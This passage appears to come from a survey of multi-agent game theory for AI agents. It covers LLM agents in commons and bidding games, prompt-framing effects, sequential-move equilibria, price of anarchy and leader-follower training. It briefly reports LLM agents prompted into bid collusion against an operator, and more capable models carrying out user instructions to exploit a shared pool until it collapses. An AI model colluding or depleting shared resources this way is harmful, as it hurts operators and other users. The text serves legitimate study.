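The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round, the agents played best responses and ended up at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds changed their actions slowly, and where they ended up depended on where they started. Agents cooperated most clearly in a second game, in which they bid for shares of a fixed resource. In the prompt for that game, Yao and colleagues explained that everyone would gain from lower bids, and advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones.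 These instructions come close to telling the agents what strategy to play, and the paper shows only three trials with them.

In the bidding game, two agents that each value the whole resource at 2 each bid 0.5 in equilibrium and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each makes 0.9. They use the whole resource either way, so the extra profit comes entirely from the operator that collects the bids, which would consider the low bids collusion.

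Restraint also broke down in larger groups when the agents could see only the total of everyone's actions. An agent can work out its own payoff from the total, but not who is holding back and who is cheating. Agents on a public server will often see only this total.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how far a single sentence can shift such choices. Four agents each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool, once and without feedback. This is the shared-server game on a different scale. In equilibrium, each agent takes about 18.4 and receives 8.5, while at the optimum each takes 11.5 and receives 13.2. The pool collapses if the group takes more than 92. The researchers pre-filled a value, varied the sentence that introduced it, and recorded the probability each of seven models gave to every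 possible answer.

One pre-filled value was 26, a bad choice by any standard because four agents taking 26 would destroy the pool. GPT-5.4 chose it with probability 0.27 when the sentence called the value "pre-selected for you" and 0.88 when it called the value "pre-filled". If four copies chose independently, this change in wording would raise the chance that all of them take 26 from about 0.5% to 60%. On average, wording that stressed the freedom to choose made agents less likely to choose pre-filled values, including good ones.

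Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that prompt wording matters more than which model answers. This may be slightly overstated, because Llama 3.3 almost never chose 26 under any wording. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and their answers might vary less with wording if they could reason. Still, the results of a single-prompt experiment reflect the prompt as well as the model, and most of the experiments described here use only one or a few prompts.

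### Do more capable agents do better together?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without a scarce resource. Ten copies of a model took turns over 20 rounds, working on tasks that required information held by other copies. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by sharing information. Over five runs per model, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

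To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, but when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. So o3 could do the work but didn't pass on the information. Bad incentives cannot explain this, because o3 had nothing to gain by withholding the information.

The experiments compare capability in quite different ways:

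| Experiment | What differed | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | General ability rating of eight models | No clear relation |
| *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* | Larger or smaller models | Larger models overloaded the resource more |
| Johnson | Adaptive agents or calculated coin tosses | Worse when capacity was scarce, better when it was plentiful |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | More or less reasoning effort | Better for Gemini, no clear change for GPT or Grok |
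| Willis and colleagues | Newer or older models | Newer ones often did worse when users wanted selfish behaviour |

These results do not establish that capability itself makes groups do worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* acknowledges that differences between its runs in personality prompts and in how the agents randomised could have affected its comparison of sizes. Yadav and colleagues tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction. In their experiment and in the energy experiment, every group consisted of copies of one model, so neither shows how a strong model behaves in a group with different models. Most of the models were also small or are now old.

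Another problem with Willis and colleagues' comparison is that a weak model can do well by failing to carry out a harmful instruction. Mistral 7B, the weakest model in an earlier version of their study, wrote nearly the same programs whether the prompt called for exploitation or cooperation. As a result, groups of its supposedly selfish programs did relatively well in the common pool game. A better model carries out the instruction to exploit, and the stock collapses. Greater capability causes this loss in one sense, but the loss starts with what the users asked for.

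Whether greater capability helps probably depends largely on the incentives. It doesn't help when each agent gains from overuse whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With the energy reserve, however, patient households would preserve it even if each cared only about itself, so thinking for longer should help. In the scarcest condition, it cut the Gemini groups' average shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102. It had no clear effect on the other two models, so it is not a reliable remedy even when restraint is in the agents' own interests.

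## Does moving in turn help agents that reason ahead?

In most of the games so far, agents chose at the same time and had to guess what the others would do. If they choose one after another and can see earlier choices, later agents don't have to guess what earlier ones did, and earlier agents can influence later ones. Roads and servers often work roughly this way, because a new arrival can see the existing load. For now, suppose that every agent knows the others' payoffs and correctly works out how they will respond.

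Such agents can solve the game by backward induction:

1. For every combination of choices the earlier agents could have made, find the last agent's best response.
2. Find the best choice for the second-to-last agent, which can foresee that response.
3. Continue in the same way back to the first agent.

The resulting strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy remains a best response after every history, including those the equilibrium never reaches. This rules out empty threats. On the two-agent shared server, suppose the second agent threatens to choose a load of 6 if the first chooses more than 3. If the first agent believes this, it does best to choose 3, which earns it 13.5 and the second agent 20.25. But once the first agent has chosen 6, carrying out the threat would earn the second agent 0, while a load of 3 would earn it 9, so a first agent that reasons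 ahead ignores the threat.

### The three games in turn order

In the protocol game, the second agent does best to copy the first. If the first has adopted the new protocol, the second gets 4 by adopting it and 3 by keeping the old one. If the first has kept the old protocol, the second gets 3 by keeping it and 0 by switching alone. The first agent can therefore expect 4 if it adopts and 3 if it doesn't, so both adopt. The same reasoning works for ten agents, even if the new protocol is better only when all ten adopt it. The last agent adopts if the other nine have, the ninth can predict this and so adopts if the first eight have, and so on back to the first.

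Moving in turn also prevents small estimation errors from leading agents back to the old protocol, as they did under simultaneous choice. If each agent estimates the old protocol's value to within 0.1, a first mover whose estimate is 3 knows that the other agent's is at most 3.2. The other agent will therefore follow it to a protocol worth 4, so the first mover need not worry about what the other agent doubts. The other agent might still be unable to switch, and the first mover tolerates at most a 1/4 chance of this, the same as under simultaneous choice.

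In the prisoner's dilemma, moving in turn doesn't change the outcome. The second agent gets more by defecting, whatever the first has done. Since the first agent can't influence that choice, it defects too, and each receives a payoff of 1.

On the shared server, moving in turn makes the outcome worse. If the first of two agents chooses a load of x, the second's best response is (12 − x)/2. The value of a unit of work is then also (12 − x)/2, so the first agent earns x(12 − x)/2. This is highest at x = 6, so the first agent chooses 6 and the second chooses 3. With three agents, the same calculation gives loads of 6, 3 and 1.5.

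| Game | Payoffs in simultaneous equilibrium | Payoffs in turn order |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol game | 3, 3 or 4, 4 (or a mixed equilibrium) | 4, 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Server, two agents | 16, 16 (welfare 32) | 18, 9 (welfare 27) |
| Server, three agents | 9, 9, 9 (welfare 27) | 9, 4.5, 2.25 (welfare 15.75) |

The first agent takes more because the second will back off. When agents choose simultaneously, one that adds a unit of load lowers the value of every unit of work by 1. If it moves first, the second agent responds by cutting half a unit, so the value falls by only 1/2. With two agents still to move, they cut three quarters of a unit between them, and the value falls by only 1/4. The first agent therefore loses less by adding load, and the total load ends up higher. If the first agent holds back instead, later agents use more. For example, when the first of two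 agents chooses only 3, the second chooses 4.5.

When two agents move in turn, the first at least earns more than it would under simultaneous choice. With three, the first earns 9 either way, but the others earn less when they move in turn. With four, even the first agent earns less, 4.5 instead of 5.76. With ten, moving in turn reduces welfare from 11.9 to 0.14, out of a possible 36.

### Where moving in turn removes bad equilibria

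*The Curse of Simultaneity* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) introduced the sequential price of anarchy, which is the price of anarchy when agents move in turn, calculated from the worst subgame perfect equilibrium under any order of moves. On the shared server, it is 1.33 for two agents and 2.29 for three, compared with 1.125 and 1.33 when they choose simultaneously.

Paes Leme and colleagues looked for games in which moving in turn gives better outcomes than moving simultaneously, and chose games whose worst simultaneous equilibria require agents to agree on a plainly bad choice. In one example, each of n agents needs to use one of two machines. One machine costs slightly more than 1, the other costs n, and the users of a machine split its cost equally. If all n agents use the expensive machine, each pays 1. An agent that switched alone would pay slightly more than 1, so this is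 an equilibrium, although the total cost is about n times higher than necessary.

Agents that move in turn avoid this coordination failure. If every earlier agent has chosen the cheap machine, the last agent will too, because its share of the cost is then as small as possible. The agent before it can count on this and so also chooses the cheap machine, and the same reasoning applies back to the first agent.

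The argument extends to any number of machines, even if each agent can use only some of them. A greedy algorithm finds the outcome. It divides each machine's cost by the number of agents able to use it and assigns those agents to the machine with the lowest share. They all choose that machine because no agent could pay less anywhere, and each relies on the later ones to join. The algorithm then recalculates the shares for the remaining agents and repeats. If no two shares are equal, the result is the only subgame perfect outcome. It doesn't depend on the order of moves, and the agents don't need to know that order.

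This outcome costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum. Suppose a machine in the cheapest arrangement costs c and serves k agents. When the greedy algorithm settles the first of these agents, all k could still have shared that machine for c/k each, so that agent pays at most c/k. The next pays at most c/(k − 1), and so on until the last, which pays at most c. Together they pay at most c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), and because k is at most n, adding up these payments over all machines gives the bound. The factor grows logarithmically with the number of agents. For 100 agents it is about 5.2, while simultaneous equilibria can cost 100 times the minimum.

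Some loss can remain even without ties. For example, suppose three agents can either share a machine costing 1.01 or use their own private machines, which cost 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The agent with the cheapest private machine uses it, because a third of 1.01 is slightly more than 1/3. Sharing would now cost the other two 0.505 each, so the next agent uses its private machine for 0.5. The last agent would have to pay the full 1.01 for the shared machine, so it also uses its own. Together they pay 1.83, when sharing would have cost 1.01.

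Agents can also get stuck when a job's running time depends on the machine. Suppose two agents each have a job that takes 1 minute on one machine and 60 on the other, and each agent's fast machine is the other's slow one. If both jobs are on their slow machines, neither agent gains by moving alone, because it would share a machine with the other's 60-minute job and wait 61 minutes. If the agents choose in turn, the first takes its fast machine, and the second then does best to take its own.

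The consensus game resembles the protocol game. Each agent picks red or blue and incurs a penalty for each linked agent that picks the other colour. The best outcome is for all agents to pick the same colour, which brings no penalties. But two groups with close links inside each group can settle on different colours, because an agent that switched alone would differ from the rest of its own group. When agents move in turn and every pair is linked, each agent after the first picks the colour already chosen, knowing that later agents will do the same. Paes Leme and colleagues observe that this efficient outcome is the only subgame perfect one.

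### What indifferent agents can do

These results depend heavily on the absence of ties. Paes Leme and colleagues state that the logarithmic bound also holds when different machines can offer the same share, but their proof covers only costs without ties. In *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior*, Bilò, Flammini and colleagues (2015) prove that ties can make the loss far larger. When each agent uses one machine, the sequential price of anarchy is at least (n + 1)/2, which for 100 agents is 50.5, compared with 5.2 under the logarithmic bound. If agents can need several machines each, the sequential price of anarchy for 100 agents is between about 96 and 100, so moving in turn barely improves the worst case.

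In the version of the consensus game where agents gain from matching, ties raise the sequential price of anarchy from 1 to 3. Simultaneous choice does better, with a ratio of at most 2, because an agent that matched on less than half of its links (by value) would switch colour. Bilò and colleagues also find a sequential ratio of 3 for the opposite game, in which agents gain from differing, compared with 2 under simultaneous choice.

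*The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) gives a small example of how ties can lead to an inefficient outcome. Two travellers have the same destination. The metro takes 6 minutes. The bike takes 3 minutes for one rider and 5 for two, followed by a walk of 1 minute by the short route or 2 by the long one. Once the first traveller has taken the bike, the second needs 6 minutes either by metro or by sharing the bike and walking the short route. Suppose the second shares the bike if the first plans to walk the short route, and takes the metro if the first plans to walk the long one. The first then needs 6 minutes by the short route and 5 by the long one, and so chooses the longer walk only because of how the second breaks the tie.

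The second traveller loses nothing by responding like this, so the outcome is subgame perfect. If the metro took slightly less than 6 minutes, the second traveller would take it in both cases, and the first would walk the short way. In practice, the first traveller also has to guess how the second will choose between two equally good options.

Ties arise easily among identical servers with identical prices. An operator could break many of them by charging slightly different fees, which would prevent some of the worst outcomes but would not by itself make moving in turn better than moving simultaneously. Groenland and Schäfer prove that on certain simple networks where all agents share a start and destination and no ties occur, the subgame perfect outcomes of moving in turn are exactly the equilibria of moving simultaneously, so the worst case is the same.

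### Congestion with few agents and with many

Road networks fall between the protocol game, where moving in turn helps, and the shared server, where it hurts. De Jong and Uetz (2019), in *The sequential price of anarchy for affine congestion games with few players*, studied networks with affine (straight-line) costs. Their two-agent example has three servers. Each user's cost equals the number of users on the first and second servers, and twice that number on the third. Agent 1 can use the first or second server, and agent 2 can use the second or third. The total cost is lowest, at 2, when agent 1 uses the first and agent 2 uses the second. But agent 1 may take the second server, since it expects a cost of 1 on either. Agent 2 then takes the third at a cost of 2, for a total of 3. The example contains ties, but slightly lowering the costs of the second and third servers makes the bad outcome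 the only one.

The total is 1.5 times the minimum, and de Jong and Uetz prove that this is the worst case for two agents moving in turn on such a network. When the agents choose simultaneously, the total can be twice the minimum. For three agents, de Jong and Uetz found the exact worst case with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. They needed to consider only two actions for the first agent (its efficient one and its equilibrium one), three for the second (its efficient one and a response to each of the first agent's actions) and seven for the third. A computer can handle the resulting 4,095 patterns of overlap. A fourth agent would need 43 actions, which makes the full calculation impractical.

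A partial calculation for four agents still showed that the ratio exceeds 2.55. Van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter (2022), in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, cite a later value of about 2.65. Moving in turn therefore improves the worst case for two and three agents but makes it worse for four:

| Affine congestion games | Worst case, simultaneous | Worst case, in turn |
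|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 1.5 |
| Three agents | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| Four agents | 2.5 | about 2.65 |
| Two agents, same start and destination | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Many agents, same start and destination | 2.5 | no limit |

Agents can also differ in size, for example if one company runs a large fleet and another a single truck. Van den Bosse and colleagues find that with two agents, moving in turn improves the worst case in all the versions they studied, but the improvement disappears as the difference in size grows.

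The last two rows of the table come from *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019). In its two-agent example, a direct road costs 4 for a single user. Agents can instead take one of two roads to a junction. The cost of one road equals its number of users, and the cost of the other is twice its number of users. From the junction, agents can continue along either of two branches, each with a cost equal to its number of users. A free link also lets an agent travel along both branches in turn.

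The efficient outcome has a total cost of 5, with each agent taking its own road to the junction and its own branch. In the subgame perfect outcome, the first agent takes the lower-cost road and then both branches, although one would be enough to reach its destination. Its cost is 3. Any route through the junction now costs the second agent at least 4, so it takes the direct road at a cost of 4, and the total is 7. If the first agent had used only one branch, the second would have joined it on the lower-cost road and taken the other branch, and the first agent's cost would still have been 3. The first agent therefore loses nothing by taking the longer route, which keeps the second agent away, and a small change in the costs makes it strictly prefer that route.

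This outcome is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the second agent were certain to take the direct road, the first would use one branch and pay 2. Moving in turn can therefore create inefficient outcomes as well as remove them.

### The master plan

With many agents, new outcomes of this kind can be very bad. Correa and colleagues describe a network in which agents follow a wasteful "master plan" because later agents will punish any that don't. In one example, where travel time can reach up to 100 times the minimum, a trip has 100 stretches, each with many parallel roads. The time each user spends on a road is 1/100 times the number of users on it, so an agent that takes one road per stretch and has it to itself finishes the trip in 1 unit of time. Connections that add no travel time also let an agent zigzag along several roads in the same stretch.

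Under the master plan, most agents travel in groups of ten whose members all take the same ten roads in each stretch. Each of these agents therefore uses ten roads in each of 100 stretches, at a cost of 10/100 per road. Its total cost is 100, when the trip could have cost 1.

An agent that departs from the plan gains nothing. Each later agent picks one stretch and joins the deviator on one of its roads there, until the deviator shares a road with 99 others in every stretch and so still loses at least 100. A punishing agent loses only 1.99, because it has a road to itself in every other stretch.

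An agent that refuses to punish loses at least 2. There are more agents than roads per stretch, so some of the last agents have to share a road. Their losses are the same whichever agent they share with, and under the plan they share with the one that refused. An agent therefore loses slightly less by punishing than by refusing, so following the plan is a best response at every point.

As the number of agents on the plan grows, the total cost approaches 100 times the minimum. In larger versions of the network, this ratio can grow without limit. Correa and colleagues prove that the worst ratio grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of agents, although the constant of proportionality is small. In one version with 60,000 agents, of which 10,000 follow the costly plan, the total cost is about 13 times the minimum.

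This construction is a weak basis for predicting what deployed agents will do. The plan requires tens of thousands of agents to know the same elaborate rules, including rules for breaking ties, much like the matching schedules that can keep no-regret learners on dominated actions. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that the construction may seem unrealistic, and note that the same network has another subgame perfect equilibrium that is efficient. They leave open whether the loss has a limit in networks without ties. The construction still shows that an operator can't assume farsighted agents moving in turn will stay within 2.5 times the minimum cost, a bound that holds for simultaneous equilibria.

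### Finding the equilibrium

Backward induction is simple to describe, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of agents. If ten agents have ten actions each, the last agent alone faces a billion possible histories. Sometimes there is a shortcut. In the cost-sharing game, an agent can use the greedy algorithm instead of searching through the histories.

Correa and colleagues prove that when agents choose routes in turn, finding a subgame perfect outcome is NP-hard, even with two agents. No fast method is known, and one that always worked would also solve a huge class of other difficult problems quickly. Their proof uses a network where the first agent wants to pass through every crossing to keep the later agents out. Its best route visits each crossing exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is a known NP-hard problem. If the agents instead choose simultaneously,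 standard methods easily find an equilibrium of the same game.

The problem is even harder with an unlimited number of agents. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete for general congestion games, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. These are worst-case results, and many particular networks will be easy. Still, they make subgame perfect equilibrium a doubtful prediction for a large network, even if all its agents are very capable.

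### Agents that can revise their choices

Deployed agents rarely choose only once. Two companies, for example, could each change their agent's protocol every month, one early in the month and the other late. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) studied games like this in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*. Two agents first choose simultaneously and then take turns forever, with only one able to revise its action in each period. Both receive payoffs in every period, and a payoff one period later counts δ times as much as a payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Patient agents have a δ close to 1.

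Lagunoff and Matsui begin with pure coordination games, where both agents always receive the same payoff. The protocol game becomes a pure coordination game if an agent that keeps the old protocol alone receives 0 instead of 3. Both agents then receive 4 if both adopt the new protocol, 3 if both keep the old one, and 0 otherwise.

If these agents chose simultaneously in every period, they could keep the old protocol forever, however patient they were, because neither would gain by switching if the other never followed. If they take turns revising their choices and are patient enough, they must end up with the new protocol, for two reasons.

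First, the agents never leave the new protocol once both use it. Let v be the lowest average payoff per period that the rest of the game can give them from that point. The agent whose turn it is can stay, which gives both agents 4 now and leaves them in the same position next period, when the rest of the game is again worth at least v. Therefore v ≥ (1 − δ)4 + δv, so v ≥ 4. Threatening to punish the agent for staying would not work, because the agents' payoffs are identical and any punishment would hurt the punisher just as much.

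Second, an agent will start the switch if it is patient enough. If both use the old protocol and one moves to the new one, they receive 0 for a period, but the other then follows and they receive 4 from then on. Switching is worth 4δ per period on average, compared with 3 for staying, so it is worthwhile if δ is above 3/4. Since the agents foresee this, they adopt the new protocol in the first period. If δ is below 3/4, they can remain stuck with the old one.

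The result extends to any number of agents and to revisions at random times, as long as no two agents can revise simultaneously. It does not hold in the original protocol game, where an agent that keeps the old protocol alone receives 3. Suppose both agents choose the old protocol whenever they can revise. An agent that found its partner on the new protocol could join it and receive 4 instead of 3, but the partner would switch back in the next period, leaving the agent with 0 instead of 3. Joining gains 1 now and loses 3 a period later, so it is not worthwhile if δ is above 1/3. If δ is below 1/3, no agent will accept 0 to start the switch. Keeping the old protocol forever is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium however patient the agents are.

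When each agent moves only once, the second can safely follow the first to the new protocol because the first can't switch back. If agents can revise their choices, the second no longer has that assurance.

*A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Yoon, 2001) shows how general this problem is. Under a folk theorem, sufficiently patient agents in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. Yoon proves that this remains true when agents can't all revise their actions at the same time, provided that every agent gets a chance to move within some limited number of periods and no agent's payoffs are just a rescaled version of another's.

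In the proof, the other agents punish a deviation by holding the deviator's payoff down long enough to cancel its gain. With alternating moves, the deviator might deviate again before all the others can respond, so each further deviation lengthens the punishment. Such punishments fail in a pure coordination game because the punishers share the loss. But in the prisoner's dilemma and on the shared server, the agents' payoffs differ, so alternating moves leave patient agents with a wide range of equilibria, from efficient to poor.

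In a later paper, *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games* (2003), Yoon explains both results through the lowest payoff that an agent can be sure of. In one example, two agents always receive the same payoff, which is 3 if both choose their better action, 2 or 1 if only one does (depending on which), and 0 if neither does. If neither does, one of the agents can raise the payoff to 2 by switching alone. When moves are simultaneous, patient agents can sustain average payoffs as low as just above 2. When moves alternate, either agent can switch and rely on the other to follow, so both are sure of 3.

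Agents whose interests are close but not identical can sometimes benefit from alternating revision if they are neither too patient nor too impatient. Lagunoff and Matsui consider games where both agents rank the same outcome first. Very impatient agents stay in whatever strict equilibrium they start in, because they won't accept a temporary loss. Very patient agents can sustain many outcomes through long punishments. Between these extremes, there can be a range of patience in which agents will accept a short loss to reach the best outcome but won't give up a good payoff now to carry out a long punishment. Lagunoff and Matsui prove that such a range exists if the second-highest payoff is less than about 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Their proof doesn't cover the protocol game, where the figure is 75% because the old protocol gives 3 out of a possible 4.

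## Does an enforced order help agents that only follow learned policies?

An operator can make agents choose one after another and show each agent the earlier choices. For this order to help, a later agent's policy must respond sensibly to those choices, and an earlier agent's policy must take that response into account. Agents that reason ahead meet both requirements, but agents that only follow learned policies may not meet either.

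In the protocol game, the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice before deciding. If the follower would match adoption of the new protocol with probability q, the leader should adopt only if 4q is at least 3, so q must be at least 0.75. This threshold is the same as under simultaneous choice, but a rational follower that sees the leader's choice always matches it.

A policy trained for simultaneous play may ignore the leader's choice, or have no input for it. Suppose half the possible followers respond to the leader's choice, and the other half choose each protocol half the time. Then q, the probability that a follower matches the leader, is exactly 0.75. If the followers that ignore the leader all keep the old protocol, three quarters of the population must respond before leading is worthwhile. If the new protocol works only when ten agents all adopt it, each of the nine followers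 must match with a probability of about 0.97.

Training agents to move in turn does not guarantee that followers learn to respond well, because agents learn only from the moves that occur in training. If leaders always keep the old protocol, followers never learn what to do when a leader adopts the new one, and leaders do better keeping the old protocol as long as followers respond badly to the new one. Some experimentation by leaders solves this, since followers soon learn that matching the leader's choice earns a higher reward. But followers experiment too, and a follower that picks at random more than half the time matches too rarely for the leader to gain by switching.

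Nobody has measured q for deployed agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models often fail to settle on the same convention, and that each agent presents its own choice as the natural one. Copying a visible choice should be easier than guessing a convention, but a leader has little basis for assuming that q is 75% when it meets an unfamiliar agent.

On the shared server, both agents receive less when the leader makes a wrong assumption about the follower. A leader that expects the follower to back off chooses a load of 6. If the follower has a frozen policy and chooses 4 regardless, the total load is 10, and the agents receive 12 and 8. Each would have received 16 if the leader had also chosen 4.

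### Agents that look only a few moves ahead

Many policies will fall somewhere between ignoring later agents and reasoning through the whole game. Groenland and Schäfer model this with a lookahead of k. Each agent sees the earlier choices and plans as if only it and the next k − 1 agents were still to move. An agent with a lookahead of 1 does what is best at the moment, while one whose lookahead covers every later agent reasons through the whole game.

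On the shared server, short-sighted agents that move in turn choose loads of 6, 3 and 1.5, the same as agents that reason ahead, so they waste just as much capacity.

Lookahead matters much more when agents split costs. Paes Leme and colleagues note that short-sighted agents moving in turn can still pay a total that exceeds the minimum by a factor proportional to the number of agents. For example, suppose each of 100 agents has a private machine that costs 1, and all of them can share a machine that costs 1.01. The first agent would pay 1.01 on the shared machine, so it uses its own. Every later agent faces the same choice and does the same, so together they pay 100 instead of 1.01. Each agent would only need to anticipate one later agent to choose the shared machine, because two agents would pay 0.505 each. If the shared machine cost 5.5, each agent would have to anticipate five.

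More lookahead can also raise the total cost. In a game adapted from one by Groenland and Schäfer, ten agents choose in turn between two machines. Machine A costs 10, split equally among its users. Machine B charges 11 to a lone user and 2 to each user if there are several. A short-sighted first agent picks A, the others join it, and each pays 1. A first agent that anticipates only the next agent's choice expects to pay 5 on A or 2 on B, so it picks B. The others follow, and each pays 2. Agents that anticipate all later choices pick A again. Groenland and Schäfer prove that more lookahead never raises the total cost if all agents have the same options, no ties occur, and each machine charges an equal share of a fixed cost plus a constant fee per user.

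In road networks, lookahead may only change who gains. Groenland and Schäfer find that on the simplest networks without ties, every level of lookahead leads to the same outcomes as simultaneous equilibrium. The outcomes differ in a slightly more complex network they give, which has three agents and two stretches of two roads each. Short-sighted agents have costs of 4.1, 5.2 and 6.2, in the order they move. With full lookahead, the costs are 3.1, 6.2 and 6.2. The total is 15.5 in both cases, so lookahead only shifts a cost of 1 from the first agent to the second.

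Short-sightedness can even protect agents. When short-sighted agents enter a network in turn, their total cost is at most 4/3 of the minimum, provided that the network is built by joining smaller ones end to end or side by side, costs are affine, and everyone has the same start and destination. Short-sighted agents also ignore the threats that ties make possible. In the example with the metro and the bike, a short-sighted first traveller takes the shorter walk.

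Ties remain a problem for agents that do look ahead. Suppose three agents choose in turn between two identical machines, and each pays 2 if it uses a machine alone or 1 if it shares. If the first two choose different machines, the third is indifferent between them. If it always breaks this tie by joining the second, the second can safely avoid the first, which is left paying 2. In the consensus game, where agents want to pick the same colour as their neighbours, Groenland and Schäfer find that consistent tie-breaking makes the outcome efficient at every level of lookahead. Developers could publish such a rule with almost no downside, because it only affects choices between options an agent values equally.

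### Training a leader and a follower together

Developers can also train policies specifically to lead and follow. In an early example, *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trained a follower network that takes the leader's action as input and learns to respond to it. The leader picks the action with the highest estimated payoff, given that response. The aim is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader does as well as it can against a follower that plays a best response.

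The tests used two small games, with 100 runs each. In Escape, both agents always receive the same payoff, and one equilibrium is worth 15 and another 30. The method reached the better one in 90% of runs, compared with 56% for the best of five other methods. In Maintain, the outcome with the highest welfare gives the leader 20 and the follower 15, but it is not an equilibrium because the leader could switch and take 30, leaving the follower with 0. The method reached this outcome in every run, while the five other methods never did.

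A third test had one car on a highway and another trying to merge. Passing first was worth 50, passing second was worth 10, and each car lost 10 in a collision. The highway car went first 72.2% of the time when it was the leader, compared with 58.2% when the cars learned independently. But the payoffs add up to 60 whichever car goes first, so this changes who wins without improving efficiency. The reported shares imply collisions in about 2.6% of cases with the leader–follower method and 0.5% with independent learning. With ten training runs per method, that difference may be noise, but there is no sign in this test that a trained order made merging safer.

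Separately deployed agents cannot depend on each other the way these policies do. After training, the agents act simultaneously, and each carries a copy of the networks needed to compute both agents' actions. In Maintain, the leader also passes up a payoff of 30 only because it is programmed to.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, examined which agent should lead. They give this example:

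| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the row agent leads, it chooses Top, the column agent responds with Left, and both receive 40. If the column agent leads, it avoids Left, because the row agent would respond with Bottom and leave it with nothing. Both then receive 20, as they would if they chose simultaneously. So the order helps only if the agent tempted to exploit the other moves first.

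Their method trains a higher-level policy to choose the order as the situation changes. They tested it on simulated robots whose joints were divided among two or three agents, all with the same reward. Average rewards were:

| Robot and number of agents | Learned order | Fixed order | No sight of others' current actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, two | 5,176 | 4,394 | 4,502 |
| HalfCheetah, three | 5,345 | 3,898 | 5,100 |
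| Walker2d, two | 4,532 | 2,845 | 3,461 |
| Walker2d, three | 4,232 | 3,451 | 3,785 |

The methods also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of order. Still, the fixed-order method did worse in every task than agents that could not see each other's current actions. With one order, it scored only about 1,200 on HalfCheetah, far less than with the other orders.

Liu and colleagues prove that changing the order in which agents act generally shifts the equilibrium, but this cannot explain results on tasks with a shared reward. If all agents share a reward and reason perfectly, backward induction leads to the best outcome in any order. The differences between orders on these tasks must therefore come from how the agents learn their policies.

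*Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Two agents share a reward of 1 if both choose A, 100 if both choose B, −100 if the leader chooses B and the follower A, and 0 if the leader chooses A and the follower B. Early in training, when the follower still responds at random, the leader earns an average of 0 from B and 0.5 from A. The leader therefore drifts toward A, and the follower gets less practice at responding to B. This is the same problem as in the protocol game, even though the agents here have identical interests.

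Zhao and colleagues' solution is to drop the order. Their network condenses all the agents' observations into one shared plan, and the agents then act on it simultaneously. On a set of StarCraft II, robot and football tasks, it beat methods with fixed and learned orders in most cases, and in all of them after further tuning. But the method assumes a shared reward and effectively a single controller with access to every agent's observations. Those assumptions fit a taxi company dispatching its own cars better than rival companies whose agents meet on a public server.

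Maintain and the highway merge are the only tests here in which the agents' rewards differ, and even there one developer trained both agents together. The results show that joint training can produce good leaders and followers, but they provide little evidence about how a leader from one company would work with a follower from another.

### Language models that move in turn

An enforced order should help identical agents most when they need to act differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of the same language model chose simultaneously without communicating. They often did better than the equilibrium benchmark when they had to match, but several openly available models did worse when the copies had to choose differently or preferred different ways of matching.

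Few experiments have the same agents do the same task both simultaneously and in turn. The most direct comparison comes from Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, who used the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone grabs the left fork, nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. They ran each condition 20 or 30 times, with five copies of the same model:

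| Model | Deadlocks, simultaneous | Deadlocks, in turn | Meals per time step, simultaneous | Meals per time step, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

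Moving in turn eliminated deadlock for three models and also for agents that acted at random, so much of the improvement came from the order itself. It did not help Claude, whose agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's. Claude's agents stayed in long standoffs until time ran out, which also counted as deadlock. The order gave every agent the information it needed, but Claude's policy did not use it well.

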